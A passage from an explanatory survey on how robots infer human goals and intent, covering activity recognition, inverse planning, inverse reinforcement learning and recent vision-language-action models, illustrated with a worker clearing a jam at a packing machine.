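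The averages also hide the system's difficulty in recognising "release", which may be the most important label for a robot about to take a carton from a worker's hand. The system never recognised when the left hand let go of something during bread-cutting. It labelled 65% of those moments "reach", 30% "put something somewhere" and 5% "take". For the right hand during pouring, it recognised "release" 38% of the time. These failures have little effect on a score that counts frames, because in the normal-speed sandwich videos a release lasted 26 frames on average and cutting lasted 787.

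Ramirez-Amaro, Dean-Leon and Cheng, in *Robust Semantic Representations for Inferring Human Co-manipulation Activities*, later used the same sandwich tree with a second robot, a full-size humanoid called REEM-C. They also tested it on people who cut bread in different ways. Accuracy was 90.64% for someone with a common style, 94.32% for someone who rolled the bread while cutting it, and 75.41% for a left-handed person. The average, including pouring and flipping, was 84.8%.

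Because the REEM-C was to use both arms, the researchers added a table that records which hand did what, and in which order. Without this record, the robot might start cutting before its other hand had put the bread in place, and cut the tabletop instead. The results are good evidence that the rules still work when styles differ. But the percentages measure how well the system labelled videos, which doesn't depend on the robot, and they don't show how often either robot completed its task.

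### Tracing an error to its cause

The strongest argument for this approach is that people can read the rules, whereas a neural network has no such rules to look up. Ramirez-Amaro, Inamura and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Humanoid Robot Skills by Extracting Semantic Representations of Human-like Activities*, applied the sandwich tree to a simulated robot that was cleaning a table. Accuracy was 80%, and the system kept getting "idle" and "release" wrong. The researchers looked up the two rules and found that they differ only in whether the hand is moving. An empty hand with nothing near it is classed as idle if it is still and as releasing if it moves. This had caused little trouble with the cooks, who mostly stood in one place, but the simulated robot moved around the kitchen and its empty hand moved with it.

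They concluded that the two rules describe the same activity. When they merged the labels, accuracy on the sandwich data rose from 92.57% to 95.43%. That rise is weak evidence, because merging two labels can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. People who labelled the videos by hand also often confused the two activities, which is stronger evidence.

A simpler explanation is that the three attributes cannot distinguish letting go of a carton from standing still. Whether a hand has just released something depends on what it held a moment earlier, but the tree receives data only about the current moment. A worker waving at a colleague would also fit the rule for "release".

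The same thing happened years later with the rule for "take", which requires a still hand. *Optimizing robot planning domains to reduce search time for long-horizon planning* (2021) reports that a participant sometimes picked up objects without pausing, so the rule failed. Engineers could again find the cause quickly, but this did not give the system the missing information. Finding causes quickly would also help anyone who has to show that a robot is safe.

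### What the three groups did next

The 2015 system is now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots*, a 2025 review, covers four main approaches to recognising intent: probabilistic models of sequences, deep neural networks, gaze tracking and combinations of several sensors. The Munich, Bremen and Chalmers groups meanwhile continued to use explicit knowledge and worked on what their first system lacked.

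Cheng's laboratory in Munich built its kitchen sink in virtual reality, and Beetz's group in Bremen also used virtual reality. Software can record the exact position of every virtual object, so it doesn't have to track colours. *Automated acquisition of structured, semantic models of manipulation activities* (2020) describes a system that records people's gaze and full-body movements as they handle virtual objects, and stores this data in a form that robots can use through KnowRob.

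The Bremen group had by then rebuilt KnowRob. A robot could use the original ontology to find out that a cup has a handle, but picking up a cup also requires a grip, a position and a force. In *KnowRob 2.0*, Beetz, Beßler and colleagues describe a version that can answer questions at this level of detail, partly by first simulating the action in a physics engine. It also keeps "episodic memories", which link a robot's sensor recordings to a written account of what it did and why. The robot can later look up how it picked up a cup and for what purpose.

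The record of purposes is a limited advance, because a robot can store the reason its own program chose an action but has no such access to a person's reasons. Generalising from these memories is a separate problem. KnowRob's *A Formal Model of Affordances for Flexible Robotic Task Execution*, a project news page, lists it as the focus of a second phase expected to begin in 2022.

The iCub of 2015 could only carry on when an action failed. Ramirez-Amaro moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where her group worked on this problem. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a robot that learns a network of causes and effects from experience. The robot uses the network to estimate how likely an action is to succeed and looks for a correction before it acts, even if the cause of the problem arose several actions earlier.

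The group also found a way to turn labels into plans. Diehl, Paxton and Ramirez-Amaro (2021), in *Automated Generation of Robotic Planning Domains from Observations*, reused the old tree rules without retraining them. Three people gave a total of 12 demonstrations of stacking cubes in virtual reality. Each time the label changed, the system compared the scene before and after and recorded an *operator*, which is an action with the conditions it needs and the effects it has. For instance, "take" might require a cube to be on the table and result in the cube being in the hand. Standard planning software could then chain operators to reach a goal.

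A simulated robot used these plans to stack cubes. With operators from a single demonstration, the system produced workable plans 92% of the time, and with all 12 it always did. The demonstrations covered only stacks of one or two cubes, but the robot could also build a stack of four cubes or two separate towers. It can therefore reach a goal that nobody demonstrated, using a sequence of steps that nobody performed. But a user has to state the goal, because the system doesn't infer it from what people do.

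The method also has to select the conditions that matter, since most facts about a scene are irrelevant to the action. Diehl and colleagues keep facts about the surroundings only if they change during the action. This is reasonable for picking up a block, where the colour of a tower across the table is irrelevant, but it would be dangerous at the packing machine. The machine stays off while the worker pulls out the carton, so the system would drop "machine off" from the conditions for that action. A planner that searches for the shortest way to reach the goal would then leave out the step of switching the machine off.

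## How can a robot work out a goal by assuming that people act for reasons?

The robot that Diehl and colleagues built could plan its own way to a goal, but a user had to state the goal first. A robot could instead assume that people usually choose sensible ways to get what they want, and infer which goal would make a person's actions sensible. This method is called *inverse planning* because it reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it.

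### Two bins

Suppose the worker at the packing machine has pulled out the jammed carton and is about to throw it away. Bin A is on her left and bin B is on her right, and both are equally likely at first. To work out where she is going from the steps she takes, a robot can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before she moves. P(actions | goal) is the probability that she would act this way if she had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the software scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

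The rule needs a model of how people choose their actions. If the robot assumed that people always take the shortest route, a single step out of the way would rule out a goal completely. Most researchers therefore use a *noisy-rational* model, in which people usually take the cheapest route but sometimes don't. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a paper on inferring goals, gives it in this form:

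P(a | s) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of the lowest-cost path to the goal that starts with action a in state s, and the sum is over all available actions. An action's probability falls exponentially with its extra cost. β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, the person acts at random, and when it is very high, she almost always takes the lowest-cost path.

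Each step toward the wrong bin lengthens the worker's route by two units, one for the step and one for walking back. With β = 1, she is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as likely to step toward the bin she wants as toward the other one. After one step to the left, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of bin A.

| Steps toward A | Probability of A with β = 1 | Probability of A with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
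| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |

The same two steps leave one robot almost certain and the other with considerable doubt. The steps don't show which value of β is right, so engineers have to choose it or estimate it from people's past behavior. The robot's conclusion also depends on the prior. If the worker uses bin B nine times out of ten, one step toward A with β = 1 raises the probability of A only to 45%.

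### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this kind of calculation with human judgement in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. If the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path didn't count against that goal. These adults seemed to consider what the dot could have done instead, which is the kind of reasoning the doubtful lamp experiments were meant to show in infants.

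In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four paths and predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that looked only at the dot's latest movement. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with people:

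| What the model assumes | Judging during the movement | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because all four models agreed on most of the animations. The high correlations alone are therefore weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from cases where the latest movement suited two goals equally well, but people still favoured the goal that fitted the earlier part of the path, which the simple rule ignores.

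The robot's estimate depends on whether it assumes the worker can change her goal. Suppose she takes two steps toward bin A and then one toward bin B. With β = 1 and a fixed goal, the robot still gives A a probability of 88%, because the step toward B cancels only one of the earlier steps. If the robot allows a 10% chance after each step that she has switched to the other bin, the probability of A drops to 49%.

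The third experiment is the most relevant to learning a job. People inferred a subgoal when the dot made a large detour, and they became more confident when paths from different starting places went through the same point. An observer could reason the same way about the worker's walk to the machine's switch. The observer would also pick out the switch by looking for whatever stays constant, as Billard and colleagues describe, but in inverse planning a longer detour is also stronger evidence of a subgoal.

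No model was best in all three experiments, and the β that best fitted people's answers ranged from 0.5 to 5. The experiments measured how well the models agreed with human observers. The dots had no goals, so the results don't show how often the people or the models would be right about a real person's goal.

### People who plan badly

People often make mistakes because they didn't think far enough ahead, but the noisy-rational model treats every mistake as a random slip. The worker might fetch a hook to pull out the carton, find that the hook is too short, and go back for a longer one. Although each step made sense given her plan, the plan itself was bad.

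In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model this kind of mistake directly. The person in their model searches for a plan but stops after considering a limited number of possible situations. She then carries out the best partial plan she has found, and plans again when she finishes it or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random, so she sometimes plans further ahead than at other times.

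To infer a goal, the software keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It checks every guess against each new observation and gives more weight to the ones that fit. It extends a plan only when the person has gone beyond the part already worked out, so it doesn't have to compute a complete solution for every goal in advance.

The researchers tested this in a game where a player collects single-use keys to unlock doors and reach one of three gems. In one run, the player used a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and could no longer reach the gem. The software still identified it as the goal. Meltzoff's toddlers similarly worked out the adult's goal from failed attempts.

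Eight people also judged the player's goal in ten runs of the game. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with those of a noisy-rational baseline. In the baseline, people are fairly likely to undo what they have just done, so it is slow to treat turning back as a sign of a different goal. This was a small pilot study, but the difference is large.

The accuracy results are less one-sided. After a quarter of a run, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the baseline. After three quarters, the new method was still at 74%, while the baseline had reached 80%. However, the baseline used the full runs in advance to help compute its policies, which would be impossible in live use. After three quarters of runs by five real people, the new method was right 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in a game of spelling words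 with blocks.

The method's slowness is a problem for robots. It took an average of 0.86 seconds per step in the gem game and 28 seconds in a computer-security task with 20 possible goals. A worker's hand can move a long way even in 0.86 seconds.

All these tests also gave the software a short list of possible goals. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed goals, so a worker who is doing something else will still appear to have one of them. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* addresses this by using what the person has done so far to propose goals, then checking the proposals with inverse planning. In its example, a player puts the letter i on n, and the program proposes the word "pink". The player then puts t on p, which doesn't fit that word.

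### Learning a reward function

A reward function can show how the worker balances speed against damage to the cartons, which a goal such as "no carton stuck, machine running" leaves out. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a demonstrator who always acts optimally. If she chooses action a₁ in state s, the reward function must satisfy the following condition for every other action a:

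Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward she can expect from then on. The sums run over all the states that could come next. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the formula holds because an optimal demonstrator picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward for being in state s is the same whatever she does next, so it drops out of the comparison.

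For example, suppose the worker pulls the carton out slowly, although a hard tug would save ten seconds, because the tug would crush one carton in five. If she loses one point for each second of stoppage, she must lose at least 50 points for a crushed carton, since a one-in-five chance of losing 50 points is as bad as losing ten seconds. The robot can infer this minimum from her behaviour but not the exact figure, and many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

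A robot may be able to do a job well without knowing the expert's exact reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their method yields a policy that performs almost as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if the method never recovers that function. This is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as seconds of stoppage and number of crushed cartons. If the robot matches the expert's average on each feature, it gets the same average score whatever the weights are.

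Real people don't always act optimally. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give every possible sequence of actions a probability:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ))

Here ξ is a whole path and R(ξ) is its total reward. The model applies the noisy-rational idea to whole paths instead of single actions. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path with one point less reward is about 2.7 times less likely. Training adjusts the weights until the paths the model predicts have the same average features as the paths people took. Many probability distributions could match those averages, so the method selects the one with the most entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

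*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same group, used probabilistic modelling to learn the preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. The model predicted a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip. Predicting the destination is the two-bins problem on a city map, with preferences learned from drivers instead of set by hand.

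Once a robot has a reward function, it can plan actions that suit its own body. Suppose it learns that the penalty is one point for each second of stoppage and 50 for each crushed carton. The worker always reaches in from the front. The robot could do that in ten seconds, but its bulky gripper would crush 40% of the cartons, for an expected penalty of 30 points. Reaching in from the side would take 25 seconds and crush 2%, for an expected penalty of 26. The robot would reach in from the side, although nobody had demonstrated that.

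A learned reward can also carry over to a different setting if the same features describe both settings, according to *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Many early methods required engineers to choose these features by hand and combined them in a weighted sum. The 2015 paper uses a neural network to represent more complicated rewards.

The learned reward could leave out the worker's safety if the features don't capture it. If the only features are stoppage and crushed cartons, switching off the machine counts as wasted time, and a robot that plans with this reward would skip it. But the worker would keep losing time in a way that the learned reward couldn't explain, and an engineer who checked how well the reward fitted her behaviour might notice that something was missing.

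### Part of the goal, or just in the way?

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a person in a kitchen moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted to store the crackers, or may only have wanted them out of the bowl's way. A robot that compares the scene before and after would treat the box's new place as part of the goal, even if the person was only making room for the bowl. Huang and colleagues used inverse planning to avoid this mistake.

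The system first tracks the position and orientation of every object in the video. It splits the video into segments in which one object moves, then compares the start and end of each segment to see what changed. For each move, it considers whether the person wanted the result, such as "crackers in storage", or was clearing a path for an object that moved later.

The system scores each explanation g with this formula, in which the person moved the object from s to q:

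score(g) = exp(−C(s→q) − C\*(q→g)) / exp(−C\*(s→g))

C(s→q) is the cost of the path the object actually took. C\*(q→g) is the lowest cost of finishing g from where the object ended up, and C\*(s→g) is the lowest cost of achieving g from the start. Together they measure how much effort the person wasted if g was the goal. A path-planning program estimates the lowest-cost routes. For the second explanation, it draws a boundary around the later object's path and finds the shortest move that puts the first object outside that boundary.

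The box at the packing machine could work as follows, if each metre costs one unit and both explanations are equally likely at first:

| | Shortest move that clears the way | Shortest move into the storage bay | Actual move | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay is far away | 1 m | 3 m | 3 m, into the bay | She wanted it in the bay (88%) |
| Bay is next to the machine | 3 m | 1 m | 3 m, further into the bay | She wanted it out of the way (88%) |

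She carried the box two metres further than she needed to clear the way in the first case, and two metres further than she needed to get it into the bay in the second.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula. When the object ends up somewhere that fits both explanations, the path it actually took counts equally against each of them and cancels out. The result then depends only on which explanation required the longer move. If the worker carried the box ten metres to the far end of the bay next to the machine, the system would still conclude that she was clearing the way.

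Finally, the system combines the intended results into one goal and drops those that were only preparation for a later result. If someone puts a bowl on the stove to cook its contents and later takes it off, "bowl on stove" is not part of the goal.

To test the system, the researchers filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock-up kitchen, four for each of 24 tasks. Each task involved cooking soup or tinned meat while a box or bottle blocked one of the steps. In half the tasks, moving the blocking object to a certain place was part of the goal. The researchers excluded videos in which the tracker lost too many object positions.

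The table shows how often each method got the entire goal right. It also gives each method's F1 score for the blocking object. This score combines the share of inferred subgoals that were correct with the share of correct subgoals that the method found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Entire goal right | F1 for the blocking object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final scene | 0% | 0.53 |
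| Every result achieved along the way | 24% | 0.57 |
| Neural network trained on the object positions | 17% | 0.47 |
| Statistical model of actions and goals | 26% | 0.54 |
| Inverse planning without the "out of the way" explanation | 29% | 0.35 |
| Full system | 47% | 0.76 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the second explanation helps, since the two methods are otherwise alike. The two trained methods had fewer than 50 videos to learn from, so the results don't show how well those methods would do with more data. The full system still got more than half of the goals wrong in at least one detail.

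The researchers call the first measure "success rate", but it concerns only the inferred goal. They also ran a robot arm in a real kitchen, where it cooked the meat and left a box of sugar alone because the box was not in its way. They present this run as an example and give no success rate for the robot.

At the packing machine, the system would drop "machine off" from the goal, because switching the machine off is only a step towards pulling out the carton. The robot would then switch it off only if engineers had listed "machine off" as a condition for reaching in. People have to write the list of actions and conditions that the system relies on.

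### Learning from its own attempts

A robot also needs to know what its own actions do. In *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015), a robot arm learned this by trial and error before it interpreted anyone else's behaviour. The approach follows co-author Meltzoff's "Like-Me" hypothesis that children use their own experience to understand what other people are doing.

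The robot handled a toy pear, a toy lemon and a toy chicken. Each could be on the left of the table, on the right, or off it. The robot could move a toy to any of these three locations by pushing it or by picking it up and placing it, which made six possible actions. It tried each action ten times with each toy from each starting position, and recorded where the toy ended up. This gave it a table of probabilities, P(final state | initial state, action).

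Then a person moved a toy. The robot used its table to infer the goal from the toy's starting and final positions, chose the action most likely to achieve that goal, and estimated its chance of success. If the chance was below 50%, it asked the person for help.

The robot inferred the right goal in all 12 combinations of toy and movement. This was an easy test, because each person moved one toy in one step and always succeeded. The robot also ignored how the person had moved the toy, so it could not tell a goal from a side effect if a box were in the way.

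The benefit came from choosing its own action. Chung and colleagues used the learned probabilities to calculate how often three kinds of robot would succeed:

| Demonstration | Copy the person's action | Choose the best action for the goal | Choose the best action or ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place the pear | 22.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Pick up and place the lemon | 52.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
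| Pick up and place the chicken | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Push the pear | 67.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Push the lemon | 57.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Push the chicken | 72.5% | 80% | 80% |

The robot was bad at picking up the pear, so it would usually fail if it copied a person who picked it up. Pushing the pear was much more reliable. This example clearly illustrates Cheng and colleagues' point. But the percentages are calculations, not counts of completed attempts, and the last column assumes that a person who helps never fails.

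Chung and colleagues also simulated an experiment on how infants follow an adult's gaze. One-year-olds turn to look where an adult's head is pointing even if the adult is wearing a blindfold, but most stop once they have worn a blindfold themselves. The researchers trained 60 simulated learners and gave a third of them experience with a blindfold. The results matched the infants' pattern. A learner that had learned it couldn't see through a blindfold applied this to the adult.

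The same reasoning could mislead a robot with a steel gripper. Its own experience would give it no reason to switch off the packing machine before reaching in, so it would also need to know how the worker's body differs from its own.

A robot can also use a model of its own actions to run simulations. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* describes a robot that watches another robot and considers several goals the other might have. It simulates different ways to achieve each goal and compares them with what the other robot did. This is inverse planning with a simulator instead of a formula for costs.

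### Demonstrations meant to teach

Huang and colleagues assume that the person in the video is trying to make the goal clear. People often do this when they teach, and it can change how they perform the task.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks. A green block and a red block are close together, and a blue one is further away. The teacher wants to show that blue should be next to green. Moving the blue block to the green one would achieve this, but it would also put blue next to red, so the learner couldn't tell which was intended. A good teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one, leaving the red block behind.

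A learner who knows that someone is teaching can also draw stronger conclusions from the same movement. Suppose the worker puts the box in the storage bay. If she wanted it there, she would certainly have done this. If she only wanted it out of the way, she might have chosen the bay or a patch of bare floor with equal probability. If the robot initially considers these two goals equally likely, it should now assign a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, to her wanting the box in the bay.

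Now suppose she is teaching the robot and knows that using the bay could confuse it about her goal. If she only wanted to clear the way, she would choose the bare floor, say, 90% of the time. When the robot sees her use the bay, the probability that she wanted the box there rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues simulated both sides of this exchange with two robot arms and 35 possible arrangements of blocks. The teacher first learned to produce every arrangement. After each success, it used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its own movements and received an extra reward if it was right. This trained it to prefer movements that made the goal clear.

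The learner then watched the teacher and inferred the goal of each demonstration. The teacher told the learner whether it was right, and the learner kept the demonstrations it had understood. The learner also practised, and received the same kind of extra reward when it could identify its own goal from its movements. With both changes, the learner learned faster and confused goals less than it did with standard demonstrations, especially when it had few demonstrations. Both teacher and learner were software, so the study doesn't show how clearly a factory worker would teach or how well a robot would understand her.

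The robot can also become too confident if it wrongly assumes that someone is teaching it. A worker who is just doing her job has no reason to avoid the storage bay. If the robot films her on an ordinary shift and treats the recording as a lesson, it will be 91% sure that she wanted the box in the bay when it should be 67% sure. An employer could avoid this by recording lessons separately and telling the robot which recordings are lessons.

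## Do robots trained on large amounts of human video learn purposes or only motions?

Inverse planning requires engineers to supply a list of possible goals, a model of how people choose, or the conditions that each action needs. A robot might be able to learn its job without any of these. Engineers could train a very large network to predict what comes next in millions of hours of video, much of it showing people at work. To predict what a hand will do beside a jammed machine, the network would have to learn something about why people reach for switches. If the engineers then trained it on some robot demonstrations, the resulting policy might pursue sensible goals even though nobody had designed any part of it to represent goals.

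This is the most serious alternative to purposive learning, because it would make explicit goals unnecessary. As with policies trained by DAgger, the two approaches should lead to different behavior only in unfamiliar situations, such as when the usual means are unavailable and the robot has to achieve the same result another way.

### From images, text and video to movement

A *vision-language-action model* has two main parts. The first is a network already trained on a great many images and texts. It converts a camera image and a written instruction, such as "clear the jam", into lists of numbers called features. The second part, the action decoder, takes these features and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the next short stretch of movement, called an *action chunk*.

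Engineers usually train the decoder on robot demonstrations by behavioural cloning. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, picks each movement from a fixed menu, much as a language model picks its next word. Newer models, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA's GR00T series, use a method called *flow matching*. During training, the software mixes each recorded action x with random noise ε:

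x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The value of t ranges from 0 (the clean action) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the recorded action to the noise. Suppose the recorded gripper opening is 0.4 and the random number is 1.0. At t = 0.5 the network receives 0.7 and should predict 0.6. When the robot runs, the software starts from a random number and moves it step by step against the predicted direction until it reaches a plausible action. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so if the worker sometimes pulls with her left hand and sometimes with her right, the policy can do either. A network that averaged the two would reach between them.

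The first part of a *video-action model* is a network trained to generate video. To produce the next frames of a scene, this network needs features that capture how objects move, bend and fall. The action decoder can use the same features to choose movements. In both kinds of model, the decoder is still trained to reproduce recorded movements, so any knowledge of a movement's purpose has to come from the pretrained part or from patterns across many demonstrations.

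### Four jobs from a car factory

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUX-mimic, a video-action model that Mimic Robotics tested with the carmaker BMW. It is built on FLUX 3, a model trained on images, audio and millions of hours of general video. Hundreds of thousands of those hours show people or robots handling objects.

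The team added 295.8 hours of its own recordings of 31 factory tasks. In 218.9 of those hours, people operated robots remotely. In the other 76.8 hours, people did the work with their own hands, wearing a torso camera and gloves with cameras at the wrists. The recordings of people working by hand contain no robot actions, so the team could use them to train only the video backbone.

FLUX-mimic receives a written instruction and five recent video frames, and its training includes predicting the next eight. Each layer of the action decoder reads the features in the matching layer of the backbone. The decoder predicts 20 actions, which cover about 1.3 seconds, and the robot carries out the first eight before predicting again. It doesn't have to generate a finished video first, because the decoder uses the features from a single step of the video-making process. Training adds the two errors together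 with equal weight:

L = L_action + L_video

The researchers tested the model on two robot arms with human-like hands. They compared it with π0.5, further trained on the same tasks, and with flow-matching policies that each learned only one task.

| Task | FLUX-mimic | π0.5 | One-task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount a control unit on a bracket | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| Insert a control unit into a fixture | 85% | 30% | 35% |
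| Place foam covers in ordered slots | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| Route a cable along a door panel | 61.1% | 5.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 82.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |

Each task's figure comes from 20 attempts, except the cable task's, which comes from 18. On the cable task, FLUX-mimic beat the one-task policy by a single attempt. On a second robot, which had simple grippers, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 both averaged 60% over two of the tasks. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 mainly on robots with grippers, so Chisari and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly with the hands partly because the body was unfamiliar.

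The model's main advantage is that it needs few demonstrations. With one hour of demonstrations of the foam-cover task, FLUX-mimic succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the one-task policy and 2.5% for π0.5. It reached 77.5% with two hours and 95% with eight. Even with 32 hours, the one-task policy reached only 70% and π0.5 only 82.5%. Predicting video during the final stage of training also helped. When that stage did not include the video prediction error, the model succeeded at the same task in 13 of 20 attempts, down from all 20.

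These results support part of the rival view. A network that has learned to predict video needs less teaching in how to handle a foam cover. But the experiment doesn't test whether the network can work out what a person wants, because the written instruction already specifies it. For the foam covers, the instruction specifies the bin, the row to fill, the direction to fill it in, and which side of the cover should face down.

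The comparison also favours FLUX-mimic because its backbone had already been trained on footage of all four tasks, while π0.5's original training included no industrial work, as far as its developers have reported. No version of FLUX-mimic was trained without the human recordings, so the results don't show how much of its skill came from them.

### Three systems with an explicit "intent"

Three other projects from 2026 are based on the opposite assumption, that a policy works better with a separate representation of intent, but "intent" means something quite different in each.

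*Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of human video. The researchers gathered 2.2 million short clips from several large collections. Software discarded clips in which hands were visible but doing nothing useful, reconstructed the three-dimensional pose of each hand, and cut the footage into single actions with a short description of each.

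Their model works in three stages. It predicts a path through space from a camera image and an instruction, predicts how a human hand would move along that path, and converts the result into robot movements. The second stage, called the "intention expert", describes a hand at each moment with 67 numbers, seven for the position and orientation of the wrist and 60 for the rotations of 15 finger joints. The last stage uses the intention expert's internal features rather than the finished hand poses, so the robot doesn't have to copy human fingers.

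The researchers measured the effect on SimplerEnv, a simulator in which a robot arm puts a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another, and an eggplant in a basket. A basic version of the model succeeded 48.4% of the time. Adding the path raised this to 52.1%, and adding the hand predictions raised it to 62.7%. When the researchers also kept the robot training from altering the first two stages, it reached 66.1%. Knowing how hands move around objects therefore seems to help a robot, but the representation describes what a hand is likely to do and doesn't include the person's goal.

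Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, define intent by the shape of the robot's own movement. Their system, MINT, uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence of positions as a mixture of slow and fast waves. For a sequence A of H positions, the amount of wave k is

F_k = Σ A_h cos[(π/H)(h + ½)k]

where h runs from 0 to H − 1. Take a gripper that rises three centimetres in four time steps, first smoothly and then with a slight wobble:

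| Height at each step (cm) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6.0 | −3.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 2.2, 2.8 | 6.0 | −2.9 | 0 | 0.3 |

The low values of k describe the overall rise, which is almost the same in both rows. The wobble shows up mostly at k = 3.

MINT compresses each chunk of movement into a series of tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook. During training, it has to rebuild the waves from the first token alone, then from the first token and the next group, and so on. The first token can reduce the error most by capturing the large, slow waves, and the later tokens fill in the detail. The researchers call the first token the "Intent token". When they plotted the Intent tokens, movements such as picking up, moving forward and rotating clockwise formed separate clusters.

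The token is useful for transferring skills. In a simulator, the researchers took the token from a single demonstration of an unfamiliar task and let the policy fill in the finer tokens to suit the scene. The robot succeeded 77% of the time. The success rate was 17% for a similar policy given an instruction in words and further training on the same demonstration, and 11% for replaying the recorded movement. When the objects were in a new layout, the rates were 68%, 8% and 12%.

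But the token describes a movement, not its purpose. MINT would probably assign the same token when the worker turned the switch, whether she was about to clear a jam or go home. MINT also extracts the token from a recording of robot actions, so it has no direct way to get one from a video of her.

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) come closer to representing a goal. They define intent as what the next stretch of behaviour should achieve under the instruction. To obtain examples, they took segments of about 1.6 seconds from robot demonstrations and gave them to a "teacher", an NVIDIA model that interprets video and text, along with the task instruction and a rough summary of the robot's movement. They prompted it to write one sentence about the change that the segment achieved or worked toward, without describing the movement itself.

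The robot's policy learns to recover the intent without reading this sentence. Halfway through its layers, the action decoder learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features from when it interpreted the segment, and to predict encodings of the sentence and of the camera image at the end of the segment. In about half of the training updates, the researchers cut off the decoder's direct access to the image and instruction features, which forced it to rely on the recovered intent. They then removed the teacher, so the finished robot has to recover the intent from its usual inputs.

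On the four SimplerEnv tasks, this raised the average success rate of a GR00T model from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from the eggplant task, which rose from 36% to 96%. The other three improved by about seven points on average. On real robot arms, the average success rate rose from 62.0% to 68.7% over four tasks, which the researchers repeated with unfamiliar objects and with distracting ones.

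The content of the features mattered, since extra capacity by itself did not help. In one set of runs, the ordinary model scored 61.5%, and a model with extra internal capacity but nothing specific to represent scored 57.0%. The model scored 68.0% when it learned to predict features of a future image, 76.0% with the teacher's intent features alone, and 85.5% with the full method.

Lee and colleagues also altered the representation while the robot was working. The robot succeeded 84.5% of the time when they inserted content from the same task, but only 45.2% of the time when the content came from a different task. When they held the content at an early stage of the task, the robot approached an object but didn't grasp it. This is good evidence that the policy uses the representation to track what it is doing and how far it has got.

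The three versions of "intent" compare as follows:

| System | What "intent" encodes | Source of the training examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-intention priors | How a human hand is likely to move | Clips of people | The result that the person wants |
| MINT | The slow, overall shape of a movement | Recorded robot actions | What the movement is for |
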